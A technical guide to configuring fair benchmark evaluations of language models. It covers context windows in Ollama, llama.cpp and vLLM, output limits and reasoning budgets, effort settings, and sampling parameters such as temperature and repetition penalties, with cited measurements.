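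Many harnesses send requests to local servers in OpenAI's format, which has no field for the context window. Ollama recommends that users of such harnesses create a variant of the model with a Modelfile and request it by its new name. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, instead adds `num_ctx` to its OpenAI-format requests by default, to keep Ollama from falling back to 4,096 tokens. The two sets of documentation seem to conflict, since adding the field would be pointless if Ollama ignored it. Setting the context window in a Modelfile works whether or not Ollama reads the field.

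llama.cpp takes the window from its `--ctx-size` option. Without it, the server starts from the model's own maximum, but Debian's *llama-server* also lists a `--fit` option, on by default, that can shrink settings the user has left unset until they fit in memory. It can reduce the window to as little as 4,096 tokens. An evaluator who relies on the default may therefore get a different window on a smaller graphics card, much as with Ollama's tiers. Setting `--ctx-size` explicitly prevents this.

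Parallel requests can divide that number. llama.cpp handles each request in a *slot*, and `--ctx-size` traditionally set the total for all slots. With 4,096 tokens and four slots, each request got 1,024, as kitaekatt (2025) explained in a proposed correction to the help text. In November 2025, a change by ggerganov (2025) let the slots share a cache, so one request can use the full amount if the others leave room.

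The shared cache is now the default, but only when the server sets the number of slots automatically. An evaluator who adds `--parallel 4` to speed up a benchmark, without also requesting the shared cache with `--kv-unified`, can cut every window to a quarter of its size. A shared cache can still run out of space when several long answers run at once. In ggerganov's original description, the server then cleared idle slots and, if it still lacked space, stopped all the active ones. With or without sharing, the safe total is the window needed for one request multiplied by the number of requests running at once, so four maths problems at 16,384 tokens each need 65,536 tokens.

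vLLM fixes the window when it starts. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends lowering `--max-model-len` if a model's default is too long for the available memory. When the cache cannot hold even one request of the full length, vLLM refuses to start, and the error message includes the number of tokens that would fit. Examples from guides need some care here. The one in vLLM's *conserving memory* sets the window to 2,048 tokens, too few for almost any reasoning benchmark.

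Lowering the window in vLLM may not free any memory, because the engine reserves a share of the graphics card's memory for its cache in advance. In the vLLM forum post *Max_model_len vs GPU memory Usage*, a user shared start-up logs for windows of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The cache had room for about 54,000 tokens either way, enough for 13 simultaneous full-length requests at the smaller window and 3 at the larger.

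### Checking that the setting took effect

In Freeman's test, Ollama gave three of the eight models a smaller context window than requested, so the evaluator has to check the setting even when the request seems to succeed.

The quickest way to check the context window in Ollama is to run `ollama ps`, which lists the models in memory and shows each one's allocated window in the CONTEXT column. The evaluator should run it soon after the first request, since by default Ollama unloads a model after five idle minutes. If the PROCESSOR column shows a split between CPU and GPU, part of the model is in system memory and will run more slowly.

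This command can also reveal that the wrong server is answering. On the Mac that Bozoğlan and colleagues used, Ollama's desktop application restarted its own server, which took back the network port. A second server with the intended context window then failed to start, and requests went to the desktop application's server without any visible failure.

Some prompts may not fit even when the window is set correctly, so the evaluator should also compare token counts. Ollama returns the number of prompt tokens it processed as `prompt_eval_count`, and OpenAI-compatible servers return it as `prompt_tokens`. Either number should match the count saved for that question. A constant difference of a few tokens probably comes from the chat template. The server has removed text if the returned count is thousands of tokens too low, as in many of Freeman's runs, or if it stops rising once prompts reach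 a certain length. A harness can check every response automatically, including those to long questions that a quick trial might miss.

The evaluator can also check the server logs, searching for "truncating input prompt" after a run in Ollama. In vLLM's start-up log, the window appears in the line that gives the maximum number of simultaneous requests. If a server rejects over-long prompts with an error that includes the window, as Docker's does, the evaluator can find the limit by deliberately sending one.

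When the server returns no usable token counts, the evaluator can check for truncation with a test prompt as long as the benchmark's longest. The prompt includes a marker near the start, such as "The storage code is 7QK-4402", followed by filler and a request for the code at the end. A random code works better than a famous text, which the model may know from training. The marker should come after the first few words, because Ollama keeps a few tokens from the start even when it deletes what follows. For an agent, the marker belongs in an early message, since the server may remove whole turns.

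If the model repeats the code from the start of the prompt, that part of the prompt reached it. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have received the code but failed to find it. Repeating the test with a short prompt shows whether the model can do the task at all, and repeating it with a larger window shows whether truncation caused the error.

### When the window is too large

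Requesting the maximum context window for every model can also cause problems, as Bozoğlan and colleagues describe. In 8,199 runs, they tested 39 open-weight models on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory and one proprietary model on its developer's servers. The models worked as agents in LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for querying databases that the researchers help develop.

Leaving Ollama's context window at its default caused a 12-billion-parameter model to take up 51 GB of memory, and free memory fell to 6%.

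A 3-billion-parameter model failed a planning task in all five attempts, although planning was otherwise the easiest of the six task types, with a pass rate of 83.2%. Each time, the model reached the 90-second limit for a turn, and the log looked just like that of a model that could not plan. With the context window fixed at 32,768 tokens, the same model took up 5.1 GB and passed all five attempts. The change is unlikely to be chance, even with so few attempts.

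The researchers discovered the problem after collecting their main results and have not rerun the tests with a fixed window. They regard the pass rates as lower bounds and think the problem penalised models that support long contexts more. Of the 2,100 agent-task failures they analysed, 542 (25.8%) were timeouts, but nobody knows how many of those came from a lack of memory. Most of the runs that timed out without calling a tool had also produced no text. A lack of memory would cause that, but a model that spent the whole time on hidden reasoning might also produce no text or tool calls.

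This error, too, mainly affects the open-weight models in a comparison. The proprietary model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ran on Google's servers, so the laptop's memory didn't affect it. It passed 28 of 30 runs. Five of the open-weight models still passed all 30 in their best session, but others may have scored lower than they should have.

The usual measure of free memory can miss the problem. In one sample it read 76% while a single model held most of the memory. In a related case, a 24-billion-parameter model failed all five runs of a data analysis task, taking 244 to 355 seconds per run, compared with 41 to 48 seconds earlier. Free memory read 53%, but the computer had filled 19 of its 20 GB of *swap*, the disk space it uses when memory runs short. Bozoğlan and colleagues recommend checking whether swap grows while the model runs, since a full but unchanging swap file does no harm.

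A sudden increase in time per question is a reason to check memory before recording a failure. Ollama can keep several models loaded at once, so an evaluator testing several models should unload each one with `ollama stop` before starting the next. The maths example needs 13,200 tokens, so a window of 16,384 leaves some margin, and one sixteen times larger would use more memory with no benefit.

### A window that fits and a window the model uses well

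A model may receive a long prompt in full and still handle it worse than a short one. In the full-window test, Freeman gave eight open-weight models the same 25 questions, first with the window almost empty and then with about three-quarters of it filled with generated nonsense. For seven of the models, the longer prompt was about 48,500 tokens in a 65,536-token window. For the eighth, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it was 24,721 tokens in a 32,768-token window. Freeman checked the returned token counts to confirm that the models had received the filler.

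A reply passed if it used a suitable element, such as a table or a chart, from a card format that a program could display. The scores therefore measure whether the model followed the required format, and a reply with the wrong facts could still pass.

| Model | Nearly empty window, of 25 | Three-quarters full, of 25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 18 | 20 | +2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (coding version) | 23 | 20 | −3 |
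| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22 | 19 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21 | 16 | −5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 20 | 13 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 17 | 12 | −5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Each model answered each question once per condition, so changes of two or three points could easily be noise. The losses of five to seven points are more substantial and large enough to affect a ranking. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was two points ahead of Qwen3-Coder with a nearly empty window and seven behind with a full one. The filler was meaningless, so real documents might help or distract a model in other ways.

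Proprietary models also get worse as the context grows. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks at seven levels of increasing context and gave every model its maximum context length. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at medium reasoning effort, fell from 72.0% to 21.3% across those levels.

Once the token counts match, the answers have room to finish and the computer has enough memory, an evaluator can reveal a real weakness on long prompts by reporting scores for short and long prompts separately. A single average depends on how many of each the benchmark contains.

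## Setting the output limit and the reasoning budget

The output limit can cut off a response before the final answer, even when the context window is large enough, and the harness then marks the question wrong. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces many such failures to copied limits that were high enough in their original setup, which was for models that don't reason at length.

### One model at seven output limits

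Verma ran the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, using vLLM and greedy decoding, and changed only the output limit.

| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate | Accuracy plus truncation rate, at most 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% | 100% |
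| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% | 93.4% |

The last column shows how much the limit could be lowering the score. With greedy decoding, a higher limit should leave finished answers almost unchanged, so the score can rise by at most the share of answers that hit the limit. At 512 tokens it could rise by 3 points, and it rose by 1.14. At 256 tokens, the score with a higher limit could be anything up to 100%, so readers can learn almost nothing about the model from the measured score.

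The 256-token score of 51.55% is also the easiest to believe, because a mediocre model could plausibly earn it, whereas a score of 0.08% looks like a fault. Only 40.8% of the answers finished, so at least 10.7 percentage points of the 51.55% came from answers that were cut off at the limit. In those cases the model had probably already stated its result and kept writing.

Setting the limit too high does little harm. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 in a second sweep, the average answer grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most answers end before reaching the limit. Seven final answers changed, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

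### Why reasoning models lose most

Qwen3-8B also has a thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning between two markers before it answers. Verma turned this mode on and kept the limit at 256 tokens. Every response used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the scorer found a few correct numbers in the reasoning.

Whether a limit is high enough also depends on the prompt. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 87.0% for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking off and a limit of 256 tokens, compared with 51.55% in the table above. The model's answers averaged 147 tokens, compared with 235 in Verma's second sweep at the same limit, so a prompt that led to shorter working probably explains most of the difference.

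If the limit is too low, a model can do worse with reasoning than without it. Skywork-R1V3 is an open-weight model that reasons about images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, it scored 68.9% with thinking off, according to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025). With thinking on, it scored 61.6% at a limit of 1,024 tokens, 72.3% at 4K and 76.0% at 16K. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a 1,024-token limit cut the score of Phi-4-reasoning, another open-weight model, from 72.23% to 53.48%. The model's answers normally averaged about 6,066 tokens.

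Many open-weight models produce much longer reasoning than proprietary models of similar accuracy. In *OckBench* (2025), DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum effort scored 82.5% using 83,600 tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 82.0% using 3,200. A limit of 16,000 tokens would leave GPT-5.4 plenty of room but cut off much of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's output.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, measured how scores depend on the limit for both kinds of model. They ran six models on four maths benchmarks with a limit of 256K tokens, which had no practical effect. They then calculated the score at each lower limit by marking every longer answer wrong. Three of the models show the range:

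| Model | Average tokens at 256K | Score at 2K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (proprietary) | 4,844 | 31.1% | 73.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (open-weight) | 8,619 | 27.7% | 60.2% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus (hosted by Alibaba) | 18,099 | 7.8% | 38.5% | 55.9% | 80.0% | 92.2% |

When both models had enough tokens to finish their answers, Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen3-Next by 2 points. With a 16K output limit it would have won by 13, and the limit alone would have added the other 11 points. Qwen-3.6-Plus had the highest score of all six models at 256K and lost the most points at 16K, so the loss depends on how long a model's answers are. Open-weight models lose points more often because more of them are verbose.

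As the token limit shrinks, scores fall first on hard questions. At 1K tokens, all six models scored zero on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while one of them still solved 48.6% of the easier MATH-500 problems.

### Finding a limit that is high enough

The evaluator can choose the limit with a trial run on held-out questions similar to the benchmark's. The trial itself needs a generous limit. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting with its models. Anthropic's *Effort* suggests starting at 64k tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. *DiffAdapt* (2025) used a limit of about 32K tokens in its trial runs, and Qwen3-4B's longest answers were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. Even for the same model, a limit that suits one maths benchmark can be far too low for another.

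The evaluator records each answer's token count, its stop reason and whether it was right. From this one run, the evaluator can calculate the score at every lower limit, using the method of Zeng and colleagues. The method is slightly too strict because it gives no credit to an answer that states its result and then runs past the limit, but this error only leads the evaluator to choose a higher limit.

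The right limit is high enough that the truncation rate is close to zero and the score has stopped rising. The acceptable truncation rate depends on the comparison. To detect a two-point gap between models, an evaluator needs truncation rates well below 2%, because unfinished answers could otherwise account for the whole gap. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a looser rule, accepting the smallest budget that keeps at least 95% of the accuracy achieved without a limit. For a model that scores 93% without a limit, this allows a loss of more than four points, which is too much for most rankings.

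Verma recommends confirming the chosen limit on a separate set of questions and repeating the calibration whenever the model, prompt, task or reasoning mode changes. It is sensible to set the limit somewhat above the longest trial answer, because the full benchmark may contain a harder question. The context window has to grow with the limit.

The evaluator should keep the same records for the final run. Many answers at exactly the limit are a clear sign of truncation, even if the median length is well below it. The evaluator should count reasoning and answer tokens separately, to see whether the reasoning used up the limit or the answer was long. Responses from OpenAI and Anthropic include the number of reasoning tokens, which Anthropic calls `thinking_tokens`. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can split the output at the marker that closes the reasoning and run the tokenizer on each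 part. The evaluator should also check what each total includes, because OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as completion tokens and xAI reports them separately.

Stop reasons are only useful if the harness recognises them. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) tested six models on a guessing game in which one copy of a model asks yes-or-no questions and another answers them. At high effort, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit. The harness was supposed to reject unfinished replies, but it checked for `max_tokens` and Google's label is `MAX_TOKENS`, so it played stray questions from the unfinished reasoning as moves. This affected 33 of 68 games, including all eight with the most documents, and Gemini lost all eight. It won six of them when Potash reran the games at medium effort.

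### Answers that never end

Some answers would reach the output limit however high it was set, because the model has started to repeat itself. Zeng and colleagues describe a small model fine-tuned on shortened reasoning. On one problem, it correctly found that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220 and those of 220 add up to 284. It then alternated between these two facts until it reached 8,192 tokens, and never gave the final answer, 284. On another problem, the same model repeated one wrong subtraction 286 times.

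The evaluator can tell loops from slow answers by rerunning the unfinished questions with twice the limit. An answer that now finishes was slow. If it still doesn't finish and its last few thousand characters repeat the same passage, it is a loop, and raising the limit again only adds tokens. If 2% of answers loop up to a limit of 64,000 tokens, they add 1,280 tokens to the average answer length. Loops can also keep the truncation rate from getting close to zero at any limit. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* found no sufficient budget on AIME, because answers that never converged lowered the score at every limit.

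Whether unfinished answers, such as those stuck in loops, count as failures can decide which model ranks first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four open-weight models on three benchmarks at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500 at the highest limit, GPT-OSS 20B led with 71.0% when unfinished answers counted as wrong. When they kept only the questions that all four models had finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%. This second method tends to select easier questions. On GPQA-Diamond, it kept 71 of 198 questions, and GPT-OSS 20B scored 85.9% on those, compared with 51.0% on the full set.

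Leaving out unfinished answers rewards a model for getting stuck on hard questions. A loop should normally count as a failure, because the user gets no answer, and the evaluator should report the number of loops. But if an answer was only slow, the limit was too low and the evaluator should rerun the question. Loops can also come from unsuitable sampling settings, especially greedy decoding, and the evaluator should correct those before counting the loops against the model.

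### Effort levels and thinking switches

An output limit cuts an answer off but doesn't make the model reason less. To change how much a model reasons, the evaluator needs a reasoning effort level or a *thinking switch*, which turns long reasoning on or off.

Open-weight models receive these settings as part of the prompt, while proprietary models take them as API parameters. Qwen3's chat template has an `enable_thinking` flag. When it is false, the template inserts an empty reasoning block and the model goes straight to its answer. *Reasoning effort*, a guide from the hosting company Doubleword, explains that a user can also write `/no_think` in a message. vLLM accepts template flags in the `chat_template_kwargs` field of a request. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models read their effort level from a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: high".

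| Model | Where to set it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | Template flag or `/no_think` | Thinking on |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | Line in the system prompt | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | `reasoning.effort` | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | `output_config.effort` | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | Medium |

Default reasoning levels can change from one model version to the next. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a harness that omits the setting tests the newer model one level lower. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

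Some services return an error when they can't apply a setting. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a request for no reasoning, and so does Claude Opus 5.5. Others ignore the setting without notice:

- Google replaced the numerical thinking budget for its Gemini 3 models with named levels. According to Potash, a request that contains only the old number runs at the default level.
- A `thinking_budget` setting that Docker documents has no effect with several providers, including xAI, Mistral and Ollama.
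- Hexter, whose tests of local coding models appeared earlier, found that `/no_think` worked on two Qwen3 models and did nothing on Qwen3.5, as Los Techies reports.

An evaluator can check whether a reasoning setting took effect by running a few questions at the lowest and highest settings and comparing the reasoning-token counts. If the counts are about the same, the server or the model is probably ignoring the setting. With thinking off, the count should be zero. *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, could verify this for only two of its four model families.

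Asking for a certain length in the prompt doesn't work reliably either. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to think for 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when asked for 1,024, it used 735, with hardly any change in accuracy.

Even when a reasoning setting works, models often use only part of the budget it allows. At medium settings, the models in *ReasonLab* used between 7% and 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed, and an eightfold larger budget added at most 2.1 points. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), turning thinking on raised the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a search task from 37% to as much as 77% with the worst prompt layout, but the model typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether the budget was 1,000 or 20,000. A report should therefore give the number of reasoning tokens used as well as the setting.

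A reasoning budget can also be a hard limit with a forced answer. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software closes the reasoning block and the model has to answer from what it has so far. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* reports that 256 tokens of thinking were enough on GSM8K and MATH-500 with this method. Verma's thinking run, with the same number of tokens but no forced answer, scored 8.4%. The two setups differ in other ways too, but "a budget of 256 tokens" doesn't fully describe a test.

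### Equal budgets, equal cost or the highest setting

Giving every model the same output limit shows which model is best when answers can't exceed that length, but as a measure of ability it favours concise models. In tests by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K by 62.4% to 48.6% with a limit of 256 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, GPT-OSS 20B scored 94.9%, the highest of the four models. On GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens, the smallest model came first with 21.2%. This ranking mostly reflects which model finished its answers, since random guessing among four options would score 25%.

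The token budget used in training also affects comparisons, because an equal limit at test time favours whichever model learned to work within it. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares a model trained with a 4k-token budget with one trained at 8k. On one test, the 4k-trained model led by 35.93% to 24.26% when output was limited to 4k tokens. At a 16k limit, the 8k-trained model led by 53.70% to 47.59%.

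Models with similar average output lengths can still have different token limits, and the difference can hurt proprietary models. Zeng and colleagues report that a version of the open-weight Qwen-8B, which they trained to reason briefly, beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 68.3% to 54.4% under matched reasoning-length budgets. The average lengths were fairly similar, at 2,313 and 1,586 tokens, but the small model had a limit of 8,192 tokens. On AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens and two other large models averaged exactly 2,048, which suggests that their limit was 2,048. The small model could therefore probably use more tokens on hard problems than Gemini could.

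Buyers would naturally compare models at equal cost. A model that needs 26 times as many tokens as another, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in *OckBench*, can still be cheaper if each token costs less than a twenty-sixth as much. In Potash's guessing game, the open-weight GLM-5.3 won 45 of 68 games for $16.26, and GPT-5.6 Sol won 49 for $120.60. These costs depend on prices and discounts as well as on the models, and prices change, so a result at equal cost should be reported with its date and the prices used.

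Potash instead tried to run each model at its own maximum effort, arguing that matching token counts would force models into settings they were not built for. This comes closest to measuring what the weights can do, provided the output limit is high enough for the models to finish their answers. But the approach has practical limits. Gemini 3.8 Flash had to run at medium because it exhausted its output maximum at high. Z.ai offered only an on-off switch for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot offered no control for Kimi K3. The highest setting may also add a lot of cost and little accuracy. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 often does only slightly better at `max` than at the level below, and suggests reserving `max` for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter.

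For a comparison of capability, the best choice is usually the highest effort at which nearly all answers finish, with an output limit calibrated separately for each model. It is better still to run each model at several effort levels and plot its score against the tokens it used, if the evaluator can afford the extra runs. Readers can then see which model scores higher for a given number of tokens and whether either is still improving at its highest setting.

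## Setting temperature, top-p and repetition penalties

Unsuitable sampling parameters can lower a score even when every prompt fits in the context window and every answer finishes. In the available measurements, the repetition penalty has lowered scores far more than temperature has, although evaluators tend to think of temperature first and many never set the penalty at all.

### From logits to a token

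At each step the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely token. The engine divides the logits by the temperature *T* and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, the probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only three, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0:

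| Token | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.731 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.269 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

Halving the temperature makes A more likely and the other two less likely. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so engines treat it as a request for greedy decoding and always take A.

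*Top-p* removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The engine sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.9, A alone is not enough, but A and B together reach 0.910, so C drops out.

Excluding the least likely tokens from sampling matters more for long answers. If each draw has a one in 10,000 chance of producing an absurd token, a 10,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A model can often recover from a stray token, but excluding the least likely ones makes a high temperature safer.

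*Top-k* keeps the *k* most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities, so a top-k of 1 is the same as greedy decoding. *Min-p* discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the example in Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, min-p is 0.05 and the top token has a probability of 0.9, so the engine discards tokens below 0.045. If the top token had a probability of only 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.01 and more alternatives would remain.

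The order of these steps can change the result even when two run records list identical settings. Local AI Master's *LLM Sampling Parameters Explained* recommends applying the repetition penalty first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, and temperature last, so that temperature doesn't affect which tokens survive. vLLM applies temperature before top-p. With the three tokens above, a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, an engine that applies temperature first gives A a probability of 0.867, which exceeds the top-p threshold, so it always picks A. An engine that applies temperature last starts with A at 0.665, so it keeps both A and B and picks B about 12% of the time.

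### How a repetition penalty damages arithmetic and code

A *repetition penalty* lowers the logit of any token that has appeared recently. Technovangelist's *repeat_penalty* gives the rule that Ollama uses. For a penalty *r*,

new logit = *z* / *r* if *z* is positive, or *z* × *r* if *z* is negative

A penalty of 1.0 changes nothing. By default, Ollama applies the rule to tokens that occur in the last 64.

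A repetition penalty is meant to stop a model from repeating the same phrases, but correct working in mathematics has to repeat numbers. In the baker problem from the first section, the model writes that 12 × 8 = 96 and then needs 96 again to subtract 70. It writes 26 as the result and needs it again for the "ANSWER" line. Suppose that at the second 96 the correct token has a logit of 2.0 and a wrong number that hasn't appeared yet has 1.9. A penalty of 1.1 reduces the correct token's logit to 2.0 / 1.1 = 1.82, so greedy decoding picks the wrong number. The model multiplied correctly but failed to copy the result. Code has the same problem, since a program has to repeat its variable names, brackets and keywords exactly.

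Even a repetition penalty of 1.1 can change which token is most likely, depending on the size of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Applied to the first token, the penalty lowers 2 to 1.82, still well above the second token's 1, but lowers 12 to 10.91, below the second token's 11. The same penalty can therefore affect two models differently even when they assign the same probabilities to the next token.

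Pape and colleagues measured the effect as part of their wider study of inference engines. They ran three open-weight models in Ollama 0.13.5, which applied a penalty of 1.1 by default, and then repeated the runs with the penalty at 1.0:

| Model | Benchmark | Penalty 1.1 | Penalty 1.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 61.87% | 73.54% | +11.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 74.30% | 75.97% | +1.67 |
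| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 90.75% | 90.75% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.27% | 28.79% | +1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 22.22% | 24.24% | +2.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA-Diamond | 37.88% | 37.88% | 0 |

With the penalty, the DeepSeek model solved about 154 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The GPQA-Diamond changes were three or four questions each, too small to mean much. Qwen3 4B's totals stayed the same, although some individual answers changed.

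Because the penalty hurt one model much more than the other, it also distorted the comparison between them. Llama 3.1 8B led the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 12.4 points with the default penalty, but by only 2.4 points with the penalty off. A proprietary model in the same table would probably not have had this handicap, since OpenAI's API, for example, applies no repetition penalties unless the request includes them.

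These runs used greedy decoding, so setting the temperature to 0 does not stop a repetition penalty from affecting the results. The penalty changes the logits before greedy decoding picks the highest one.

Users have also seen the problem outside benchmarks. GLM-4.7-Flash is an open-weight model that many people run locally. In the forum thread *DISABLE REPEAT PENALTY or set = 1.0*, danielhanchen reports being in contact with more than 40 people, many of whom had trouble with the model until they disabled the repetition penalty. People with a problem are more likely to write in, so these reports don't show how common it was, but the fix is consistent with the measurements.

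### Whether Ollama still applies the penalty

In November 2025, *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025) listed a default repetition penalty of 1.1 for Ollama and 1.0 for llama.cpp. A copy of the manual from late November 2026 lists Ollama's default as 1.0 (disabled), so the default changed during that year. Local scores may include the old penalty if they predate the change or come from an old installation.

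An evaluator can't tell from the manual alone what a particular server does. The same table in Ollama's manual still lists the default context window as 2,048 tokens, which has been out of date since 2025. A model's Modelfile can also set its own penalty, which overrides the program's default. An evaluator can check for a `repeat_penalty` line with `ollama show --modelfile`, but the safest course is to set the penalty to 1.0 explicitly.

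OpenAI's API format has two other penalties, which subtract from the logit instead of dividing it:

new logit = *z* − presence penalty − (frequency penalty × number of earlier occurrences)

The presence penalty applies once to any token that has already appeared. The presence and frequency penalties are off at 0, whereas the repetition penalty is off at 1.0, and mixing them up can reverse the intended effect. If a program puts a frequency penalty of 0.3 into the repetition field, a repeated token's logit rises from 2.0 to 6.67 (2.0 / 0.3), making repetition much more likely.

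### Where an omitted value comes from

Pape and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0 for every engine, but the Ollama runs still applied the repetition penalty because it was a separate setting with its own default. When a harness sends only a temperature, the server uses its own defaults for top-p, top-k, min-p and the penalties.

The evaluation harness may send a value for a sampling setting that the evaluator never chose. If the request omits the setting, the server uses a default. vLLM takes defaults from the developer's `generation_config.json`, which comes with the weights, unless the evaluator starts the server with `--generation-config vllm`. Ollama takes them from the Modelfile that comes with its own copy of the model. If the model's files don't contain a value either, the engine uses its own default.

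Until November 2026, Ollama's default temperature and top-p also depended on which API address the harness used. If a request to the OpenAI-compatible address specified neither setting, Ollama set both to 1.0, whatever the model's own file contained. The same request through Ollama's own API used the model's values. According to release notes copied by Releasebot, version 0.40.14 corrected this.

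| Route | Temperature when the request omits it |
|---|---|
| vLLM | From `generation_config.json`, otherwise 1.0 |
| llama.cpp | From the launch options, otherwise 0.8 |
| Ollama, its own API | From the Modelfile, otherwise 0.8 |
| Ollama, OpenAI-compatible API, before 0.40.14 | 1.0 |
| Ollama, OpenAI-compatible API, from 0.40.14 | From the Modelfile, otherwise 0.8 |

The developer's configuration file for Qwen3 sets a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode. If a request doesn't specify a temperature, vLLM would use 0.6, llama.cpp would traditionally use 0.8, and an older version of Ollama would use 1.0 through its OpenAI-compatible endpoint. Evaluators using these three tools could all truthfully report "default settings". With a proprietary API, the developer's default applies, and some reasoning models don't support any other value.

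Harnesses also disagree about what to send. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond:

| Implementation | Default temperature |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss evaluation code | 1.0 when run from the command line |

OpenAI appears twice in this table with different values. The prompts also differ, since openbench's prompt describes every model as a helpful assistant and the gpt-oss code sends no system message. An evaluator whose score differs from a published one should therefore compare both the prompts and the temperatures before attributing the difference to either.

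### Values that developers recommend

Developers of open-weight models usually publish sampling values on the *model card*, the page that accompanies the weights. The values below are for models released in 2025 and early 2026. Later versions in the same family may need different values.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.6 | 0.95 | Top-k 20, min-p 0 |
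| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.7 | 0.8 | Top-k 20, min-p 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models | 0.6 | 0.95 | |
| gpt-oss | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, general use | 1.0 | 0.95 | Repetition penalty off |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, tool calls | 0.7 | 1.0 | Repetition penalty off |

The first four rows come from the developers. The GLM-4.7-Flash values come from a post by danielhanchen, which links to a version prepared for local use by Unsloth, a company that repackages open-weight models. The post also advises lowering min-p in llama.cpp to 0.01 from the default, which it gives as 0.1.

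The right temperature varies between open-weight models and can vary between uses of the same model. Qwen3's values depend on whether thinking is on, and GLM-4.7-Flash's depend on whether the task involves tools. An evaluator who turns off thinking in Qwen3 but keeps its `generation_config.json` runs the non-thinking mode with the values meant for thinking.

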